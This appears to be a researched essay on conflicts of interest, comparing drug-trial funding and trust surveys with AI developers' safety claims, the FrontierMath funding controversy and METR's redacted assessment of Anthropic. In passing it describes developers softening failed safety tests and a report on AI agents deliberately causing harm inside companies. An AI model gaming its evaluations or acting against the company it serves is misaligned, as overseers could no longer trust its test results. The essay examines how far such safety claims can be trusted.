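Most people don't read trial summaries, and the news they read often leaves out the funder. *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases* found that press releases about industry-funded studies mentioned the funding 14% of the time in 2011 and 41% in 2015. The 2015 figure comes from only 17 studies. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues report that even in leading journals, fewer than 20% of trial summaries name the funder, although reporting guidelines recommend it.

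In 2019, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are wary of industry-funded research* found that 58% of US adults say they trust findings less when they hear that an industry group paid for the research, while 32% say it makes no difference and 10% say they trust them more. Among people with high scientific knowledge, 80% say they trust such findings less, compared with 30% of those with low knowledge. The Dutch result is a reason for caution about these answers, because a survey question about funding makes people think about it, while a line at the bottom of a summary may not.

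Pew also found that 57% of respondents trust research more if its data are open to the public, and 52% if an independent committee has reviewed it. A company can meet both conditions without changing its owners.

### Distrusted companies, widely used medicines

Most Americans take prescription medicine, but few trust drug companies to act in the public's best interest. In an April 2026 poll of 1,343 adults by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 21% trusted them a great deal or a fair amount to do so (KFF (2026)). KFF's *Public Views on Prescription Drug Costs* (2026) found that 66% of adults currently take prescription medicine and 31% take four or more.

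Drug companies' low ratings are partly about prices. In the same KFF survey, 72% said the government does too little to limit drug prices, and 43% had not taken a medicine as prescribed in the past year because of its cost. Someone can think that a company overcharges and still believe that its pills work. People in pain may take a medicine despite serious doubts because the alternative is worse, so use of a product, whether a drug or a chatbot, is weak evidence of trust.

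Strict regulation does not make an industry popular. Drug companies, unlike most software companies, need permission to sell each new product. Yet Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, from August 2025, found that about six in ten Americans viewed the drug industry negatively, while 59% viewed the computer industry positively.

The public seems to want drug approval to be hard to get. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Opinion, the FDA and Public Health* (2026) describes a POLITICO poll of 3,851 adults in March 2026, in which 52% wanted the government to slow approvals to make sure new drugs are properly tested and 33% wanted the earliest possible access. The newsletter belongs to Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter testing, but the figures come from POLITICO. In Navigator Research's *Healthcare and MAHA* (2026), 67% of registered voters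 chose a statement that approval means a medicine's benefits greatly outweigh its side effects. The statement also included a promise of access to every medicine that could protect people, so some probably chose it for that reason. Navigator's pollsters advise political allies and recruited respondents from an opt-in panel.

People doubt that the FDA is free from pressure, but many still believe what it tells them. In early 2026, KFF found that only 36% had a lot or some confidence in it to act without outside interference. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark divide Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies*, from the same period, found that 62% were confident that the FDA gives trustworthy information about public health. Confidence was 67% for career scientists at federal health agencies but, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, only 43% for the agencies'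 leaders. Here at least, the public judges agency leaders separately from the experts who work for them.

Doctors are largely responsible for turning doubtful company claims into decisions that patients accept. KFF found that seven in ten adults trust doctors and other health care providers to act in the public's interest, and an August 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 87% were confident in their own provider's information. Doctors also have conflicts of interest. In the Dutch experiment, psychiatrists who had recently had a visit from a drug company representative rated the summary 0.63 points more credible than other psychiatrists did, whether or not it disclosed funding. The visits may have made them less critical, or less sceptical psychiatrists may have been more willing to accept visits.

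### Registration, approval and lawsuits

Patients can rely on a drug company they distrust partly because other people can catch it misleading them. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase in a public database, name the main outcome, and later post the results. Outsiders can then see that a trial took place and check whether the sponsor switched to a more flattering outcome. Sponsors have often posted results late or not at all, and Tijdink and colleagues argue that registration is not enough without the original protocols and data on individual patients.

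A company must convince the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and FDA scientists can rerun the company's analysis of the trial data instead of relying on a published summary. But the FDA often accepts a comparison with a placebo, so an approved drug may be no better than an older one. Drug companies' fees also pay for much of the review.

Patients harmed by a drug can sue, and in 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval does not protect makers of brand-name drugs from claims that they failed to warn of a danger. Lawsuits also help people who never took the drug, because they can force companies to release internal documents like those that exposed selective reporting.

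These safeguards reduce but don't remove the need to trust the company. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew that the imaginary drugs had FDA approval, and they still rated company-funded trials lower. Approval may have settled whether a drug was fit to sell, but the doctors also had to decide whether it was the right one to prescribe. Cochrane's review can't show how far registration has reduced sponsorship bias, because many of its trials took place before registration was compulsory.

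### Which safeguards AI developers face

AI developers face weaker versions of some of these safeguards and lack others entirely.

| Safeguard | Drug companies in the United States | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public record of tests before they begin | Compulsory for most trials | None; developers choose which tests to run and can leave out results |
| Approval before release | Required, with patient-level data | Not required in the United States or the European Union |
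| Penalties for false safety statements | Regulators, prosecutors and patients can act | A 2025 California law covers large developers' statements about catastrophic risk; investors can sue listed companies |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Long established | Under way, but courts have settled few of the main questions |
| A professional between company and user | A doctor must prescribe | Usually none |

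The California law also requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and to report serious incidents to the state. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The European Union's AI Act goes further. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of the most powerful models, test the models itself and order their removal from the market. But it acts after a model is released, whereas the FDA decides before a drug is sold. China does require a security assessment and registration before a company offers a chatbot to the public, though its rules are largely about controlling content.

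Lawmakers could fairly easily require developers to register AI safety tests. Developers would list each dangerous-capability test before running it, state which result would count as a warning, and publish the outcome, favorable or not. This would make missing results visible, though it would not show whether the tests were any good. An equivalent of FDA approval would be much harder to create, because regulators cannot count catastrophes that have not happened the way they count deaths and recoveries among thousands of patients in drug trials.

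Liability has a similar limit. The threat of lawsuits can make a developer careful about the harms New Mexico alleges against xAI, which have identifiable victims and damages the company can afford to pay. It is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

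## Economics papers: measuring how much a conflict of interest costs in credibility

Kesselheim's experiment and its European successors each tested one conflict, a drug company paying for a trial. An AI developer's conflicts are more varied. Its staff may own shares, its chief executive may have staked a reputation on the product, and the company decides who sees the test data. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) compared many kinds of conflict in a single survey about research papers, mostly in economics. They then tried to estimate how much less a finding is worth as evidence when its author has a stake in it.

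### Nine findings, rated before and after disclosure

In autumn 2023 the researchers surveyed 1,500 US adults through YouGov and emailed about 15,400 economists. After dropping everyone who failed an attention check, they had answers from 1,280 members of the public and 1,246 economists. They classified 469 of the economists as leading, based on membership in a prestigious research network or a University of Chicago expert panel.

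Each person read nine short vignettes in random order. A vignette began with a finding, for example that a trading strategy makes money, and the respondent rated how believable it was, from "not at all" to "completely". The respondent then learned something about the author, such as a consulting fee from a firm that uses the strategy, and said how much this raised or lowered their belief in the finding. Barrios and colleagues told everyone that the articles were high-quality and came from respected peer-reviewed journals.

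The researchers converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% fall, "seriously undermines" as a 50% fall and "completely makes me distrust the results" as a 100% fall, with matching figures for increases. Trust fell by 28% on average. In the seven economics vignettes alone, it fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. The table shows some of the results.

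| What respondents learned | Everyone | US public | Ordinary economists | Leading economists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company responsible for an accident hired the firm that declared your house safe | −51% | −52% | −51% | −49% |
| A drug's maker funded the study of the drug | −35% | −34% | −38% | −34% |
| The author had a consulting fee from an interested company | −40% | −45% | −39% | −29% |
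| The author had a research grant from an interested company | −34% | −38% | −33% | −28% |
| The author was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% | −45% | −42% | −36% |
| The company supplied private data, and the result suited it | −27% | −32% | −23% | −20% |
| The company supplied private data, and the result did not suit it | −13% | −21% | −5% | −6% |
| The data's owner could review the paper and control its findings | −52% | −46% | −58% | −55% |
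| The data's owner had waived that right | +12% | +3% | +23% | +19% |

The accident vignette is the closest to an AI safety claim. A professional testing company checks your house for toxic substances after an industrial accident and finds it safe, and you then learn who hired the testers. People initially believed this finding more than any other, but all three groups lost about half their trust in it. The drop may have been so large partly because the danger was to the respondent's own home, and partly because the testers had no published article in which to declare who was paying them, so some people may have assumed that someone had hidden it.

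### The presence of money counts for more than the amount

A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust in the trading study by 37%, and a fee 100 times larger, $1 million, reduced it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues think this small difference is hard to explain if people believe researchers sell their results, because a larger payment should then distort the results more. It fits better if people suspect motivated reasoning, in which a researcher who likes a sponsor honestly comes to see the evidence the sponsor's way. Another possible explanation is that each respondent saw only one amount, and $10,000 may have sounded like a lot without another fee to compare it with.

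If the pattern holds for companies, shrinking a financial stake will reassure people less than removing it. People who react mainly to whether money is involved may care little that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares.

People minded some sponsors much less than others. One vignette described a study of supermarket chains by an author who had been an expert witness in a similar case. When the author had testified for a chain, trust fell by 20%, or by 36% if respondents also learned of a $400,000 payment. The drops were roughly half as large when the author had testified for the US Department of Justice. The American doctors showed the same preference for public money, and *Beware of vested interests* cites large surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia in which people found privately funded or company research less credible. But in the supermarket vignette,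 the government's witness always found that big chains hurt shoppers and the chain's witness always found that they helped, so some respondents may have been reacting to the conclusion rather than to the sponsor.

The prospect of a future job can also reduce trust. Trust in a paper arguing that chief executives are underpaid fell by 42% when the author was seeking a board seat, and by 30% when a company offered the author a board seat two years after publication. Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management raises a similar doubt. Authors and trustees can't easily disclose this kind of conflict because the job may not have been offered yet.

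Economists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest in their own field. When the author of the trading study had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and 36% among economists who study industries and competition. In the supermarket study, it fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among competition specialists. Specialists had trusted findings in their own field no less than the other group did to begin with, so Barrios and colleagues conclude that they underestimated their colleagues' bias. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on very few people. By the paper's counts, the survey reached only about 70 competition specialists, split into groups of around a dozen across the six versions of the trading vignette.

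### Who controls the data

The ride-sharing vignette tested whether a conflict of interest reduces trust less when the result goes against the interested party. Respondents read that the benefits of ride-sharing outweigh its costs, or the reverse, and then learned that a ride-sharing company had supplied the data. Trust fell by 27% when the result favored the company and by 13% when it did not. Economists nearly ignored the conflict when the result hurt the company, but the public's trust still fell by 21%, compared with 32% when the result favored the company.

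Ordinary readers therefore gave some credit for an awkward finding, though much less than was logically justified. *Values in environmental research* describes two related experiments in which scientists stated their values before reaching a conclusion about a chemical. The first moderately supported the idea that people trust a scientist less when the conclusion matches the stated values, and the second supported it only weakly. Even so, specialists may give a developer some credit for publishing a worse risk rating than the market wanted.

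Respondents read about a paper that used data from the payment company Visa and found Visa's business practices efficient. Some then learned that Visa had a contractual right to review the paper and control which findings became public, and their trust fell by 52%, the largest fall in the survey. Others learned that Visa had waived those rights, and their trust rose by 12%. That rise came almost entirely from economists, while the public's trust rose by 3%, too little to distinguish from zero.

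In this vignette Visa could suppress results as well as read the draft, so the 52% is best read as the credibility lost when a company has the power to censor. Everyone also knew from the start that the data were Visa's, which may be why people trusted the paper less than most at first, and why a waiver could help. Economists, many of whom have negotiated for private data, knew what Visa was giving up. Someone unfamiliar with such contracts may hear "waived the right to review" and learn mainly that Visa had such a right.

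A waiver also leaves the owner with other means of control. Barrios and colleagues describe leaked internal messages from the ride-sharing company Uber. An academic who had finished a paid study for Uber asked for data for an independent, unpaid one, and executives worried about losing "editorial control". A senior employee replied that the risk was low because Uber could help frame the study and "we also decide what data we share with him". ANU Reporter (2024), an Australian university magazine, reports that Meta paid for research on whether Facebook's algorithms spread misinformation during the 2020 US election. A later investigation suggested that the company had adjusted its algorithms to influence the results, without the researchers' involvement.

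On the website ProMarket, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues propose that journals refuse papers whose data providers keep any right of review beyond protecting confidential information, and require authors to publish their data agreements. The contracts that outside evaluators sign with AI developers raise the same questions about review rights and disclosure.

### From lost trust to lost value

Readers may already trust a paper less because they suspect a conflict of interest before anyone tells them about it. A 28% reduction in trust therefore does not mean that a conflicted paper is worth 28% less than one without a conflict. Barrios and colleagues use a simple model to separate the reduction in trust from the difference in worth.

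It starts with a reader who gives a claim some probability of being true, π, before any study. A study with power 1 − β has that chance of confirming a true claim, and it has a chance α of confirming a false one. If the study confirms the claim, the reader should believe it with what the researchers call the post-study probability, or PSP:

PSP = (1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

The numerator is the chance that the claim is true and the study confirms it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the claim is false and the study confirms it.

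Now suppose that the author has a conflict of interest and that it turns a fraction u of the unfavourable results into favourable ones. More true claims get through, because a share u of those the study would have missed (βπ) now pass, but so do more false ones:

Biased PSP = [(1 − β)π + βπu] / {(1 − β)π + βπu + [α + (1 − α)u](1 − π)}

The conflict-of-interest discount, D, is the percentage by which the biased PSP is lower than the unbiased PSP. A survey can't measure D directly, because before disclosure the reader doesn't know whether the paper has a conflict. If the reader thinks a fraction λ of papers have conflicts, their belief before disclosure is a weighted average, λ × biased PSP + (1 − λ) × unbiased PSP. Disclosing a conflict lowers the reader's belief from that average to the biased PSP, and the percentage drop is the trust reduction, r.

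Writing the biased PSP as (1 − D) × PSP, the PSP cancels and leaves 1 − r = (1 − D) / (1 − λD). Rearranged, this gives the discount in terms of two things that researchers can estimate:

D = r / [1 − λ(1 − r)]

For λ, Barrios and colleagues went through 551 papers that the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, published between 2019 and 2023. They found a potential conflict in 39% of them, most often data that other researchers could not freely obtain. With r = 0.28 and λ = 0.39, the discount is 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72) = 0.28 / 0.72, or 39%. (That it equals λ is a coincidence.)

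If a paper without a conflict of interest is worth 100 and a conflicted one is worth 61, a reader who expects 39% of papers to have conflicts values a paper whose status is unknown at 0.39 × 61 + 0.61 × 100, or about 85. Learning that the paper has a conflict lowers its value to 61, a fall of 28%.

The credibility discount is 58% for a paper whose data provider kept the right to review it, and 13% for one whose author had only published a book taking the same side.

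These figures depend heavily on λ. In the October 2024 version of the paper, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2024) used the same survey but counted conflicts in 59% to 65% of papers and found an average discount of 53%. Neither count measures how common respondents thought conflicts were. Few members of the public know how often economists' papers have conflicts, and economists suspect that their colleagues hide some. Only 2% said without qualification that other economists disclose their conflicts adequately, although 78% said so of themselves.

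### An invented safety claim

The same arithmetic can apply to a claim that an AI model is safe. The numbers below are invented for illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, half are safe (π = 0.5). An honest test passes 80% of the safe models and 5% of the unsafe ones, so 400 safe models and 25 unsafe ones get a clean result. A reader who sees a clean result should be 94% confident that the model is safe, since 400 / 425 = 0.94.

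Now suppose the developer runs the test and its interest turns one in five bad results into a good one (u = 0.2). This doesn't require lying, since the developer might rerun a failed test with gentler prompts or decide that a failure was a fault in the test. Of the models that had failed, 20 of the 100 safe ones and 95 of the 475 unsafe ones now pass. That makes 420 safe models and 120 unsafe ones with clean results, so the reader's confidence should be 78%, and the discount is 1 − 0.78 / 0.94, or 17%.

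The chance that a model with a clean result is actually unsafe has risen from 6% to 22%. For a safety claim, this increase matters more than the 17% discount, which makes the change look mild.

The discount also can't exceed 47% in this example, even if the developer turned every bad result into a good one. The test would then tell the reader nothing, and confidence would stay at 50%. A fairer measure of the damage may be how far the test moves the reader. The honest test adds 44 points of confidence and the biased one adds 28, so the bias has destroyed more than a third of the test's value as evidence. By this measure, Barrios and colleagues understate the loss when they report an average discount of 39% and say that a conflicted paper is worth 61% of a clean one.

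The same bias lowers a sceptical reader's trust far more. A reader who first gave the model a 10% chance of being safe would reach 64% after the honest test and 28% after the biased one, a discount of 56%. A reader who began at 90% would reach 99% or 97%, a discount of about 2%. Similarly, survey respondents who believed a finding least at first usually lost the most trust in it after disclosure. A conflict of interest should therefore reduce trust in a distrusted developer more than in an admired one, even if their tests are equally biased.

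### Adding respectable partners

Developers usually offer to involve another party, such as a charity, a board of trustees or an outside tester, and rarely offer to exclude the company itself. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested how much reputable partners help. They described a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful, and varied who would carry it out. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, a US government health agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. One to four of them could take part, which makes 15 combinations.

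The researchers recruited 526 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each person to one combination. Participants rated the partnership's fairness on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as whether it would hide findings that did not suit its members. A second experiment, with 627 people, covered the possible health benefits of genetically modified grain and replaced the CDC with the Food and Drug Administration.

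| Partners | Perceived fairness, trans fats | Perceived fairness, modified grain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and Purdue | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Kellogg's, Purdue, government agency and nonprofit | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Purdue, government agency and nonprofit | 5.29 | 5.03 |
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Nonprofit alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |

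Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Purdue's effect was about 0.2 each time, too small to be statistically significant, and the government agencies made no difference. Kellogg's with three respectable partners was rated higher than Kellogg's alone, but the partners did not fully offset the effect of including it. In the trans fats experiment, every partnership that included Kellogg's scored below every one that did not.

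Kellogg's involvement also made people less willing to act on the results, for example by changing their diet. Their willingness was 0.68 points lower in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. As Besley and colleagues expected, most of this effect (0.61 and 0.44 points) was associated with the drop in perceived fairness, but their analysis can't prove that one caused the other.

By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the effect of Kellogg's on fairness was about 0.7 standard deviations in the first experiment and a little over 0.5 in the second. The effect of company funding on the American doctors' confidence was about 0.2. The doctors could judge a trial's methods and results, while Besley's participants had only a list of names for a study that had not yet happened, so the names were bound to count for more. However, a less popular company than Kellogg's might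 have had a larger effect, since the researchers chose it after a pre-test in which students liked it better than similar food companies.

A third experiment asked 222 people to explain their views in writing. Of those whose partnership included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, and one was reminded of the tobacco industry. But 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. If people judge a developer's ownership in the same way, a company owned jointly by investors and a charity or trust would look better than one owned by investors alone, but worse than the charity or trust on its own.

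### Bad motives count, good ones may not

Telling people about motives directly also has a lopsided effect. Eom and Choy (2025), in *Exposure to different motives of scientists moderates responses to scientific consensus*, studied attitudes to cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Learning that scientists agree it is safe generally made people more favourable to it. The effect was weaker among people who had also read about scientists' financial motives, because this reduced their trust in scientists. Reading about scientists' wish to help society made no difference.

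This is awkward for companies that advertise a mission, since it suggests that good intentions don't make a reassurance about safety more credible, while a profit motive makes it less credible. The comparison is imperfect, because people may already assume that scientists mean well and learn nothing from being told so, whereas many Americans assume the opposite about AI companies. Prissé and colleagues did find that good intentions raised trust in invented AI companies, but their descriptions of those intentions included actions, such as using customers' feedback, as well as aims.

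### Why the percentages may be too high

Barrios and colleagues told respondents at the start that the survey was about conflicts of interest. They argue that this could have made their estimates too low, because people who expect a conflict start with less trust in the paper to lose. They found no significant change in answers as people worked through the vignettes, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because everyone had read the introduction before the first vignette.

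The order of the questions probably matters more. Each person rated a finding, learned of a conflict and was then asked how much this changed their belief, which makes it hard to answer "not at all". The Dutch psychiatrists, who did not know what the experiment was about and saw only one version of the summary, rated a company-funded trial just 2.5% less credible than one with no funder named. In the American survey, learning that a drug's maker had paid for a study reduced trust by 35%. The drugs, people and scales differ, but a gap that large must be partly due to the method.

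The researchers seem to recognise the problem. In January 2026 they updated the study's public registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest*, with a plan for a version that compares different groups of people instead of the same people before and after.

The conversion of verbal answers into percentages is another weak point. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, to do the same conversion. It gave 50% for "somewhat" and 75% for "seriously", while they had used 20% and 50%. They kept their lower figures to be cautious. The choice doesn't affect which conflicts people mind most, but it could greatly change the average and therefore the discount.

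People also react less strongly to conflicts of interest in practice than in surveys. In the two economics journals the researchers examined, other authors cited papers with conflicts about as often as papers without them. A study of medical journals that they discuss found that papers with disclosed industry ties were 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of recommended reading for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues suggest that the people who compile such lists hesitate to offend powerful authors. That may be true, but readers in a hurry may also forget about conflicts that trouble them in a survey. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear.

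One result does support the size of the effect. The researchers put published estimates of how much more often central bankers find that their own banks' bond-buying works into the model, which predicted a 16% reduction in trust. In the nearest vignette, where an author had testified for the government, trust fell by 14.5%. The match is encouraging, but the two situations are not very alike, and reductions across the survey ranged from almost nothing to 52%, so some vignette was likely to come close.

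### From papers to companies

These findings concern papers that the researchers told respondents were good. Nobody gives readers that assurance about a system card, which is a reason to expect a conflict of interest to reduce its credibility more. A professor with a consulting fee also has a salary and a reputation that don't depend on the sponsor, while a developer's whole income may depend on the model it is describing.

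The biggest difference is that readers of a system card already know who wrote it, so in the model λ is close to 1 and disclosure has almost no effect. In the invented example, a reader who suspected nothing would lose 17% of their trust on learning of the conflict. One who thought 39% of such claims had conflicts would lose 11%, and one who assumed that all of them did would already be at 78% and lose nothing. The discount for a conflict is 17% in every case. An experiment that told people "the company that makes this model also tested it" and found no change in belief would therefore not show that people trust the company's tests.

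When people already assume a conflict of interest, only news that the conflict is smaller than they thought can change their trust much. The Visa vignette is the best available evidence of how people respond to such news. Economists found the research more credible when Visa gave up its power over the findings, but the public's view barely changed. Respondents were also told of Visa's waiver as a fact. By contrast, OpenAI has not published the board document that defines its safety committee's powers, so even specialists have to guess how much control the company has given up.

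## Evaluators that depend on the developers they assess

Developers often let outsiders test their models so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developers' own claims. Most of these evaluators are small nonprofits, and they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, for internal data and sometimes for money. In the survey of economists and the public, respondents lost about half their trust in a paper when they learned that the company supplying the data could control the paper's findings. Some developers have similar powers over the evaluators who test their models.

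### FrontierMath and its undisclosed owner

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems secret because a model that has seen the answers in training can score well without being able to do the mathematics. In an article quoted in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the news site Ars Technica wrote that this secrecy would stop AI companies from training on the questions.

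Readers did not know that OpenAI owned the questions in FrontierMath, a math benchmark built by Epoch AI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before December 20, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch then named OpenAI as a funder but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

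In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch, who goes by the name Meemi, made the arrangement widely known. AINews quotes Meemi's complaint that contractors should have known, before agreeing to the work, that it might help improve AI. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had worked on the benchmark told her nobody had informed them of OpenAI's exclusive access.

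Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on LessWrong that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder". He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later clarified, however, that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention an AI company without naming it. In that case, Epoch could have told contributors enough to decide whether to take part, but did not.

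Outsiders also had little protection against cheating. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Besiroglu also mentioned a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that this set did not exist yet. Epoch was still finalising its 50 problems, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

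In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch published the score, which shows it was willing to embarrass its funder. The score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because OpenAI's test used a different version of the model, and probably a different amount of computing power and partly different problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Its *Funders* page now lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and Epoch says there that it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish. OpenAI remains a client, and Epoch's 2026 projects for it include an audit of FrontierMath's data. The page doesn't list fees for commercial work and may omit jobs worth less than $30,000, so readers can find most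 of Epoch's conflicts of interest but can't tell how large they are.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose tests Anthropic cited in its system card, refuses payment for assessments like the one it published on November 5, 2026, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic supplied only free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. From mid-August until October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

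During that work, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. An outsider reading a system card has no comparable access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The same calculation for models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its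 models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The public can't examine most of the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

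The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic could still redact material, but METR was free to publish its broad conclusions. Anthropic therefore had less control than Visa had in the survey vignette, where the company could suppress the findings themselves. But readers who see a conclusion without its evidence have to trust METR, much as readers of a system card have to trust the developer.

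Anthropic's reason for removing material is plausible, but the same reason could also be used to hide embarrassing evidence. METR's staff saw what Anthropic removed, which makes blatant abuse less likely. But they also reported that much of it could be interpreted in several ways, and readers who can't see it have to accept METR's interpretation.

### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's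 main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public report could be accurate in every statement and still leave readers more reassured than Anthropic's own staff were. Readers without the private version had no way to notice this.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

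METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. METR had reason to be suspicious of such surveys, because it had earlier found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

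After METR published this criticism in May, Anthropic gave it more access, which is good evidence that an evaluator does not have to flatter Anthropic to be invited back. But the evidence covers only fairly mild disagreements, because METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if METR announced, just before a profitable release, that a model was too dangerous to sell.

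### Who pays, and who controls publication

METR depends mainly on donors. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its fundraising page says that it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Developers still subsidise it in kind. METR says on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that ended the relationship would therefore raise METR's costs as well as ending its access.

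The terms vary even for the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote private reports for the participating companies. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

| Project | What developers provided | What developers controlled |
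| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath, 2024 | Money from OpenAI | When Epoch could name OpenAI, and who else could see the problems |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Access to internal models and evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Which non-public evidence METR could publish |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 2026 | Access to staff and data, and free tokens | Whether to remove any non-public information |

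Anthropic has published a standard under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the requirement of financial independence but has more difficulty with operational independence, because it needs Anthropic's permission to assess the company's internal research.

Anthropic has hired or recruited other evaluators, including SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses. Accenture therefore gains when customers think Claude is safe, whether or not Anthropic pays it for the evaluation.

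### Donors who own part of a developer

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still rely on a donor who invested in that developer. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and was a non-voting observer on its board. He is also the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Much of his giving goes through Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

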